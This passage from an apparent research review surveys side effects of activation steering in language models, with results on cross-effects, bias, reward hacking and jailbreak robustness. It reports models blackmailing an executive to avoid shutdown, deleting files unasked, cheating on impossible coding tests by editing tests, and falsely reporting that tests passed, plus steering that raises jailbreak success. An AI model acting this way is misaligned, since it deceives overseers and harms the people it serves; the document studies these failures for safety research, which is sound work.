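3. Some measured effects have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, whereas steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.
4. For such a pair, the prediction must get at least one of the signs wrong.

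If the true effects were 0.4 and −0.3, the best shared prediction would be their average, 0.05, which misses each by 0.35. The asymmetry may arise because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on the model's uncertainty may address less of the question.

The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both were significant, or 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen. Stricter tests confirmed all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of the 53 on Qwen. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also reports asymmetric effects for refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

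In the three models, cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. Asymmetry alone would have allowed a much better result, since 59% to 65% of the squared size of the effects among steerable behaviours was symmetric. The best of several adjusted versions of cosine similarity reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so an operator would need the matrix to choose it. Similarity to the refusal vector correlated slightly negatively with the measured effect on refusals in all three models, so a low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

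### Forecasting cross-effects from unsteered text

A vector that detects a behaviour can differ from one that produces it, as Sadeghi and Becker found. Ong and colleagues use this difference to make forecasts that don't have to be symmetric. They need only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, scored by the judge, and no steered text:

1. Train a linear probe r_j for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the hidden state a few layers above the point of steering.
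2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the hidden state at this later layer from the one at the steering layer.
3. Use W to carry the steering vector v_i forward, then take its dot product with the probe.

The forecast effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is therefore

⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

Suppose that W turns the vectors for A and B into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the probes for A and B are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The forecast effect of A on B is then 0.5 and that of B on A is −0.5, even though the vectors W produces are perpendicular. The method can also forecast effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because the affected behaviour needs only a probe.

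Ong and colleagues tested the method by comparing the forecast and measured rankings of each new vector's effects on the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could detect reliably. The average rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would score only about 0.83 to 0.91. Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Replacing the predicted change in hidden states with the change measured during steering helped noticeably only on Gemma-3-12B.

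Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own largest predictions. The method is clearly better than cosine similarity at ranking effects, but a matched comparison found no statistically significant difference in how well the two predict direction.

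The forecasts also miss most of the large effects. The top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the top tenth of measured effects, although the predicted direction was right for at least 90% of those. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change was a better way to find the largest effects. The best method overall copied the measured effects of the most similar vector and reached a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52. Similar vectors therefore tend to have similar side effects on other behaviours, even though their similarity is a poor guide to how one affects the other's target. Both methods, however, require data from earlier steering experiments.

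All of these results depend on the judge's scores. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement with the judge met the preset standard on only four. The forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing which behaviours to test than for deciding that a vector needs no testing.

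### Cross-effects among safety behaviours

Ong and colleagues used one steering method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, compared five on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets. They steered the models toward answering harmful requests, away from hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) and away from demographic bias, then measured the changes in everything else. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of those changes:

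entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Changes of 1, −2, 0 and 12 points give an entanglement of 6.1. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives more weight to a single large change, but it also counts an improvement as entanglement.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Average entanglement for the most affected category was above 10% on Llama and around 5% on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, but it was measured only with multiple-choice tests.

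The direction of a side effect could depend on the model and the method. Steering against statements that contradict a supplied document made Gemma choose more left-leaning opinions and Llama more right-leaning ones. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against false answers to factual questions, one method also reduced contradictions of supplied documents, while contrastive activation addition increased them. Steering that worsened one safety score could also improve another. Steering Llama and Qwen to answer harmful requests made them less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

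Siu and colleagues normally rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, steering was at least as effective against hallucination and refusals, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target, usually offered a better compromise. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. In one case, steering Llama against hallucination still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

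### Social bias

When a steering vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, the feature's label can suggest which behaviours to check, but it isn't a reliable guide. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or political views. General knowledge scores stayed fairly stable between steering factors of −5 and 5, so most changes in this range were cross-effects rather than general degradation.

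Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for the feature about immigration. As with the feature for month names, a label does not show how a feature will affect the output, or even whether a feature about bias will increase or reduce bias.

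Some broad effects were useful. Steering with features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. Anthropic used only multiple-choice tests and steered the model on the question as well as the answer. In preliminary tests, written prompts had comparable side effects on questions about abortion and immigration, so steering is not the only method that causes them.

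A bias score can improve because steering changed a behaviour that was not its target. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, found that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 30% are relevant but not stereotyped, and 20% are irrelevant. If steering replaces half of the irrelevant answers with relevant, non-stereotyped ones, the share of those answers rises to 40% and a score based on that share improves, although the model gives as many stereotyped answers as before.

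Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes hidden states more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mainly along a few directions. Directions for unrelated behaviours would then overlap more, so steering one would affect the others. This is still a hypothesis, but the result is a reason to test steering on the exact model version that will be used, because a vector that works on the base model may have a different effect after fine-tuning.

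### Unexpected signs in Claude models

Anthropic's experiments on larger models also produced effects that the vectors' names do not suggest. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors represent concepts and do not imply that the model has feelings. In one test, the model was working as an email assistant when it learned that an executive planned to shut it down. It also had evidence that he was having an affair. With the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, the model blackmailed him in 72% of runs. Subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector reduced the rate to zero.

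Other results were harder to guess:

- Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten.
- Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.
- Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

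The safest direction to steer also depended on the behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tests that it could pass only by cheating, it cheated in about 65% of runs with the "calm" vector subtracted and about 10% with it added. But adding the vector also made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher. Steering toward desperation increased cheating from about 5% to 70%, sometimes without any emotional language in the text, so a reader could not always tell from the output that steering was responsible.

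Calm-like vectors had a harmful effect in another setting. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's testing, describes experiments on coding sessions in which an earlier version had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut each session off just before the action and had the model continue under steering. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and traits such as caution had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

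Amplifying a bad concept can also prevent the bad behaviour. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code suppressed the search because the model treated the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made a misaligned action more common and strong amplification made it rarer. An operator who tried only one strength could therefore be wrong about which effect amplification has at other strengths.

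Anthropic also steered against the model's internal features that represented being in a test. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' harmful requests, while deception changed little. As a control, the researchers steered with vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, so it is less likely that the rise came merely from disturbing the model by that amount.

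### Steering toward automated grading

An online research update, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), describes a similar experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. The vector came from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one stated that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. Although neither statement concerns morality, steering changed the model's behaviour on many alignment tests.

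Steering toward automated grading led the model to make harmful choices more often in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage, and lowered its scores on TruthfulQA. In a text-based adventure game, the model killed and sought power more often but deceived and manipulated less. It also blackmailed slightly less in another test. Steering toward human grading made the model cheat less against a chess engine, but also made it more sycophantic and led it to cheat more on impossible programming tasks. Refusals of harmful requests did not clearly change.

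One commenter pointed out that the original prompts varied both who evaluated the answer and whether it would be judged on correctness or overall quality. The commenter separated the two contrasts, removed their overlap and steered with each. Each entry in this table gives the result at a strength of −0.1 and then at +0.1. Positive steering is toward automated grading, correctness or both. The reward-hacking gap compares how well an answer satisfies a flawed grading rule with how good it is overall.

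| Vector | Murder | Leaking secrets | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 54%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 13, 23 | 87.0%, 82.3% |
| Machine or human only | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 | 87.0%, 83.8% |
| Correctness or quality only | 56%, 78% | 50%, 92% | 18, 15 | 84.8%, 84.2% |
| Random | 66%, 72% | 78%, 62% | 18, 17 | 84.1%, 85.1% |

Harmful actions rose with the emphasis on correctness, while reward hacking rose with the idea of a machine grader. The original vector had combined these two concepts, which affected behaviour differently. Another follow-up used a vector built from prompts with and without a human grader to steer away from human grading. This did not increase harmful actions in the murder and espionage scenarios, so the increase seems to depend on adding automated grading, not just removing the human grader.

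The random vector also affected harmful actions, which makes those results harder to interpret. At a strength of 0.1, it shifted the rate of leaking by 16 points, as much as the original vector did but in the opposite direction. At 0.3, the difference between adding and subtracting it was 18 points for murder and 46 points for leaking, while its effects on TruthfulQA and reward hacking stayed small. Ong and colleagues found almost no effect from random vectors, but they scored ordinary answers on a graded scale. A long scenario that ends in one yes-or-no decision may be much more sensitive, because small early changes compound. An operator running such tests would need several random vectors as controls to learn how much the result varies regardless of the concept.

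## When steering meets the measured target and misses the intended one

Operators judge steering by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result they want, such as a classifier's score or a judge model's rating. Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy without achieving the intended result. When the proxy is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. For example, a model steered toward formality might put "hereby" in every sentence, which could earn a high score from a formality classifier without satisfying any readers.

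Steering can fail in this way at three points:

- The steering vector can capture a correlate of the concept, something that merely accompanied it in the training examples.
- The decoder can find text that the classifier overrates.
- The evaluator can reward the wrong thing, so that an experiment counts a miss as a success.

None of these failures requires the model to intend anything. Adding a vector and reweighting probabilities are fixed arithmetic operations that favour whatever the vector or classifier measures. The failures would occur even in a model with no information about how anyone would evaluate its text.

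### Vectors that capture a correlate

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether contrastive activation addition moves a model toward an answer's meaning or just toward its letter. The paper uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in social situations as taboo, normal or expected. In the examples used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector toward "expected" could have been a vector toward the letter C.

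To separate the two, they kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. They then measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it steered away from, first by the original letters and then by meaning. A change of 3 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 20. These are averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

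| Meanings of A, B and C | Change by original letter | Change by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Steering followed the letter more than the meaning under every new assignment, and under two of them it pushed slightly away from the intended meaning. A test with the original letters would have shown only the gain of 4.63. When Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 and shuffled the rows, a vector built toward C favoured Z or 3, wherever that label appeared on the page. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect.

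This effect is partly a fault of the design, since varying the letters across the training examples should average out much of it. It also depends on the data. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, steering followed the letters on average, although it followed the meaning in one of the four models. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments, steering mostly followed the meaning.

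Correlates can also be other behaviours. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming made the model show more awareness of being evaluated, but features related to sycophancy raised this awareness by a similar amount. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the scheming features isolate scheming.

*CorrSteer* (2025) selects sparse autoencoder features whose activity correlates with success on a task, and warns that some of these features may accompany success without causing it. As a check, it computes a side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that got worse. If steering changes 50 answers and 10 get worse, the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio shows that steering helped on that test, but not that the feature represents the intended concept.

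### Text that the classifier scores wrongly

In classifier-guided decoding, a higher steering strength λ magnifies the classifier's errors. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and suit the concept equally well, but the classifier's estimate for one of them is 1.5 times too high. Steering makes that token 1.5 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, 7.6 times at λ = 5, and 58 times at λ = 10.

The reverse happens when the aim is to avoid something, because steering then removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, looked for such errors by comparing automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. They reduced toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways:

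- A training filter removed documents with high toxicity scores before training.
- An output filter generated up to four complete texts and returned the first that a classifier rated below 0.01, or the lowest-rated one if none qualified.
- PPLM steered the model at every token with a classifier's gradient.

Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored the continuations. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

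| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then had 49 annotators rate 300 texts for each setting, with at least three annotators per text. The average human rating of toxicity fell along with the automatic score, so the methods reduced toxicity. Human ratings and automatic scores differed for texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of these texts harmless.

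Suppose a classifier flags 100 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones as toxic. If detoxification eliminates 95 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, two thirds of the remaining flags are wrong. Lowering the toxicity score further would mostly remove harmless text. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The training filters also passed the classifier's biases into the model. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering raised cross-entropy more on the sentences about actresses. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. When the filtered model was prompted with tweets, the automatic score still rated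 its continuations as toxic more often for African-American English (22% of prompts) than for white-aligned English (14%), but human annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both.

These bias measurements concern training filters, not PPLM, though Welbl and colleagues expect related problems there. They also prove that a filter can have such a bias and barely raise cross-entropy. If an output filter lets every text through with probability at least ε, it raises the cross-entropy of a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would raise the cross-entropy of a 100-token text by at most 0.046 nats per token. This is below the limit of 0.5 that Chalnev and colleagues set for steering vectors, so their limit would not exclude such a filter. The percentages from 2021 are out of date, but the calculation about wrong flags applies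 to any imperfect classifier.

### How quality changes as optimisation grows

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask what happens to true quality when a system optimises a proxy harder and harder. They rescale the proxy score x so that the unmodified model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A setting θ, such as the steering strength or the number of answers in best-of-n selection, determines how the scores are distributed after optimisation. The argument has three premises:

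1. Raising θ shifts probability toward higher proxy scores. For any two settings, the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with x.
2. A small increase in θ changes the logarithm of the density by an amount that also increases with x. Answers below some score lose probability, and answers above it gain probability.
3. True quality r(x), the average quality of answers with proxy score x, is bounded and never negative.

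Khalaf and colleagues conclude that mean true quality either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They call that point the hacking threshold when quality rises and then falls. A corollary extends the result to exponential families, which include distributions tilted in proportion to exp(λx).

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Suppose r(x) is 1 for scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and for scores above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Under a tilt of exp(λx), mean quality is 0.41 at λ = 0, 0.58 at λ = 3, 0.32 at λ = 20 and 0.95 at λ = 300, so it changes direction at least twice. The proof relies on a theorem about how often an average can change sign, but applies it to a function that itself changes with θ, which the theorem doesn't allow.

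The argument holds for exponential tilts and best-of-n selection if we also assume that r(x) itself has at most one turning point. This assumption is plausible for a proxy that is informative over most of its range and misleading near the top, but an operator would have to check it.

The premise holds, for example, when true quality is x²(1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3, and the tilt is again proportional to exp(λx).

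| λ | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | KL divergence from unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.093 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.094 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.066 | 1.30 |

True quality peaks near λ = 2.5, falls back to its unsteered level at λ = 6, and is about a fifth below that level at λ = 10. An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

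In their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues selected among whole answers. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which they treated as the measure of true quality, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. When the small model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, it was best not to optimise at all.

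For a single token, the common steering equation is also an exponential tilt, with the token's score in place of x. The repaired argument therefore applies to one step. It doesn't apply to a whole text steered at every step, because each chosen token changes the later contexts and scores.

### When a safety filter comes first

Some systems use two proxies. They sample N answers, discard those that a safety classifier rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passed the classifier.

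Selection can turn a small error in the filter into a large one, even when the filter and the reward model have excellent average accuracy. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and receive higher rewards than any safe answer. The system returns one of these answers whenever at least one is sampled. The probability of this is 1% with one sample, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500.

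Whether this happens depends on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with the classifier Llama Guard 3, and measured true safety with another classifier. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

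They also tested a method that limits how far selection can depart from a random choice among the accepted answers. This caps how much selection can amplify the filter's errors, but it can't remove unsafe answers that passed the filter. With the better reward model, the method gave a rate of 8.7%, worse than taking the top answer.

Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only whole answers sampled independently, not stepwise methods. They suggest that repeated steering toward high proxy scores may amplify filter errors more strongly, but they have not tested this. There is therefore little direct evidence on gaming in classifier-guided decoding. Of the experiments on overrated or wrongly flagged text, only Welbl and colleagues' tests of PPLM involve steering at each token.

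### Evaluators that count the wrong thing

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used activation addition to steer Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", and a judge model wrongly labelled some of the resulting texts evil. As the steering grew stronger, the share of texts labelled evil rose, dipped and then rose again. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which are only loosely related to evil. The judge's instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense.

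The researchers rewrote the instructions to require that malicious harm or cruelty be the dominant meaning, and added examples of sadness and guilt that should not count. These changes substantially reduced the false early peak. An operator using the original scores to find the weakest effective steering strength might have chosen one that only made the text gloomy.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues doubt that replacing yes-or-no labels with scores between 0 and 1 would be enough, because the judge could still give partial credit to loosely related words. In a separate check, judges that reliably followed instructions produced similar curves, while a small base model did not. But agreement between judges can't reveal a fault in their shared instructions.

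Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and open-ended answers can support different conclusions about steering.

### How well the remedies work

**Stopping at the turning point.** HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the setting with the highest true quality. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so the operator must have access to a better evaluator at least once. Stopping also doesn't correct the proxy. In the example with quality x²(1 − x), the best tilt raises mean quality from 0.083 to only 0.094, while answers with a proxy score of 2/3 have a quality of 0.148. If quality has several turning points, the first peak may not be the highest.

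A second, held-out judge can expose errors specific to the classifier used for steering, but not errors the two share. Welbl and colleagues used different classifiers to filter outputs and to evaluate them, but both were trained on online comments, and it took human ratings to show how often high scores were wrong.

Some newer work adds human checks. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes comparing the main judge with two models from other developers and checking several hundred ratings by hand. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels in 94% of cases. A judge with high overall agreement can still make systematic errors on a few concepts.

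A judge can score the concept and the text's coherence separately. Multiplying the two scores penalises text that merely repeats the concept word, much as AxBench's harmonic mean does, but it doesn't catch fluent text that expresses a related quality instead of the concept. If the judge wrongly gives a sad text 60 out of 100 for evil, and gives it 90 for coherence, the text still gets 54% of the maximum. Keeping the vector fixed while changing an incidental feature, such as the answer letters, as Gao and colleagues do, tests for such correlates more directly.

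### Steering coding agents away from cheating

Researchers have also used steering to reduce a model's own specification gaming. Coding agents, which edit and run programs over many steps, sometimes cheat to pass tests. ImpossibleBench measures this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or hard-coding the expected output. The experiments below all steer hidden states directly, so they are more relevant to per-token methods than the selection studies are.

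*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, describes subtracting a "cheating direction" from a coding model's hidden states. Over 103 tasks, steering while the model processed the prompt lowered the cheating rate from 7.8% to 3.8%, and steering the whole sequence lowered it to 1.0%. But the share of tasks solved legitimately fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with prompt steering and 13.5% with whole-sequence steering. Steering prevented about four to seven cheats and lost about ten legitimate solutions.

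Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, had much better results with Qwen3.5-27B. They used 108 passages in which the model had committed to cheating, and trained a vector to make those passages less likely and honest alternatives more likely. Adding this vector as the model reasoned cut cheating on impossible tasks from 27% to 0%, while the solve rate on the original tasks rose slightly, from 75% to 82%.

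They also tried activation capping, a form of projection clamping that sets only an upper limit on the component along the cheating direction. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or lower without significantly changing the solve rate. However, adding a written list of principles against cheating to the prompt reduced it to 2% without access to the model's internals. Meek and colleagues expect such prompts to become less effective in long sessions, where steering may be more useful. Their vectors also reduced reward hacking on questions outside programming, after some retuning. The main limitations are that they tested only one model and built the vectors using labels from a judge model.

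Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, steered against a possible cause of cheating instead of cheating itself. They had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, went well or badly, and took the mean difference in hidden states between the two kinds of story. The stories contained no cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, this "task badness" measure rose as failed attempts accumulated and typically rose further before the model cheated.

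The unsteered model almost always cheated on an impossible task, and subtracting the vector reduced the cheating. Strength here is a fraction of the hidden state's length. The last column gives, only for runs without cheating, the share of replies after a failed submission in which the model pointed out that the tests contradicted each other.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies noting the contradiction |
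|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not reported |
| −0.125 | 83% | not reported |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a strength of −0.25, the model still recognised that the task was impossible and kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting a vector for desperation at the same strength reduced cheating less, to 64%, and a random vector had no effect. Steering against task badness also reduced cheating in two other models, from 18.7% to 4.0% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 42% to 20% in Gemma-4-31B. The steering had no effect on Gemma in a second test, where the instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden.

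At −0.5, cheating disappeared, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after receiving output that showed a failure. An operator could not have relied on its reports. Steering met the measured target of a low cheating rate but did not produce the intended result, an agent that works honestly and reports when it can't succeed.

Ordinary evaluations would not have revealed the problem. On a solvable version of the same task, the model succeeded in all 20 runs at −0.5 because its belief that the tests had passed was correct. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These drops would have suggested only a modest loss of ability. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating such steering on tasks where success depends on noticing failure.

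## Steered models under adversarial prompts

Most steering studies test models on ordinary prompts, but some users write jailbreaks. Steering can affect how well a model resists them, which researchers measure by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. It can also affect how often the model makes the opposite error, overrefusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

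### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé require three levels of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities, and control specificity means that it preserves related behaviours. Robust specificity means that it preserves those related behaviours even under attack or when the prompt contains misleading information.

Suppose an operator steers a model to stop refusing questions about making a prop knife for a play. Control specificity requires the model to keep refusing requests for bomb instructions, and robust specificity requires it to refuse them even when they appear inside a jailbreak prompt. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering papers and benchmarks. Eight checked general specificity, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

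### Reducing overrefusal

Goyal and Daumé steered four instruction-tuned models from 2024, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, toward answering harmless requests that sound harmful. They compared five methods: the mean difference, a linear probe, a vector trained on example answers, ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation. ReFT-r1 combines the training objectives of the probe and the trained vector. Partial orthogonalisation computes separate directions for false and genuine refusals and removes some of their overlap before steering.

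They also tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Partial orthogonalisation does this by design. For the other methods, they included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of wanted behaviour. They chose the steering strengths that most increased compliance with harmless requests relative to compliance with harmful ones.

The safety test used 100 harmful requests, first alone and then combined with 25 existing jailbreak prompts. A classifier scored the answers, with 1 meaning fully safe. Each cell gives the unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

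| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on direct requests | Safety under jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

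Every method made every model less safe under jailbreak prompts. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly did not fall much, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Within each model, the methods that reduced overrefusal most also tended to reduce resistance to jailbreaks most.

Explicit protection helped little. For the mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1, the average loss of safety under jailbreak prompts was 0.17 with or without it. For the trained vector, protection cut the loss from 0.23 to 0.12, but it also cut the average gain in compliance from 0.16 to about 0.10.

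The same steering effect can cause a small loss of safety on direct requests and a large one under jailbreak prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean-difference vector lowered safety from 0.97 to 0.93 on direct requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 under jailbreak prompts. If these scores are treated as probabilities, steering divided the odds of a safe answer by 2.4 on direct requests and by 3.3 under jailbreak prompts. The effect lowers the safety score more when the model was already close to complying. Llama 3.2 3B shows a similar pattern, but Gemma does not, because steering made it slightly safer on direct requests.

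Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation that could also apply to Gemma. When they plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation, harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless requests. A vector that promotes compliance in that region therefore affects both. The plot supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because two dimensions leave out most of the hidden state.

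### Misleading documents

The problem also occurs beyond refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered the models to answer from a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, if a document named Duke as the 1994 college basketball champion, the model was supposed to answer "Duke", although Arkansas had won.

Steering raised accuracy on such questions by 0.08 to 0.27 and changed accuracy without any document by at most 0.07. When the supplied document was related but irrelevant, such as one about the 1996 champion, the correct answer was again the one from training, and accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.25. On Gemma it fell from 0.14 to between 0.01 and 0.04. The training examples had shown the models when to follow a document and how to answer without one, but not when to ignore one.

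### Vectors learned from harmless data

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a compliance vector, which is an obvious risk because it makes a model refuse less, and an output-format vector, which might seem safe. The compliance vector came from the contrast between helpful and refusing replies to 100 harmless instructions. The format vector, for answers in the data format JSON, came from 400 prompts with and without a formatting instruction. The developer controlled the steering, and the attacker could only send prompts and read the replies.

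Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 0% on Llama 3 8B, and from 18% to 1% on Gemma 7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. But steering also raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, both when the researchers sent them directly and when an automated attack rewrote them based on the steered model's replies.

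| Model and test | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, direct | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B, direct | 3.25% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, rewritten | 77% | 88.75% | 94.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten | 71% | 79.5% | 81.25% |
| Gemma 7B, rewritten | 71% | 90.25% | 93.5% |

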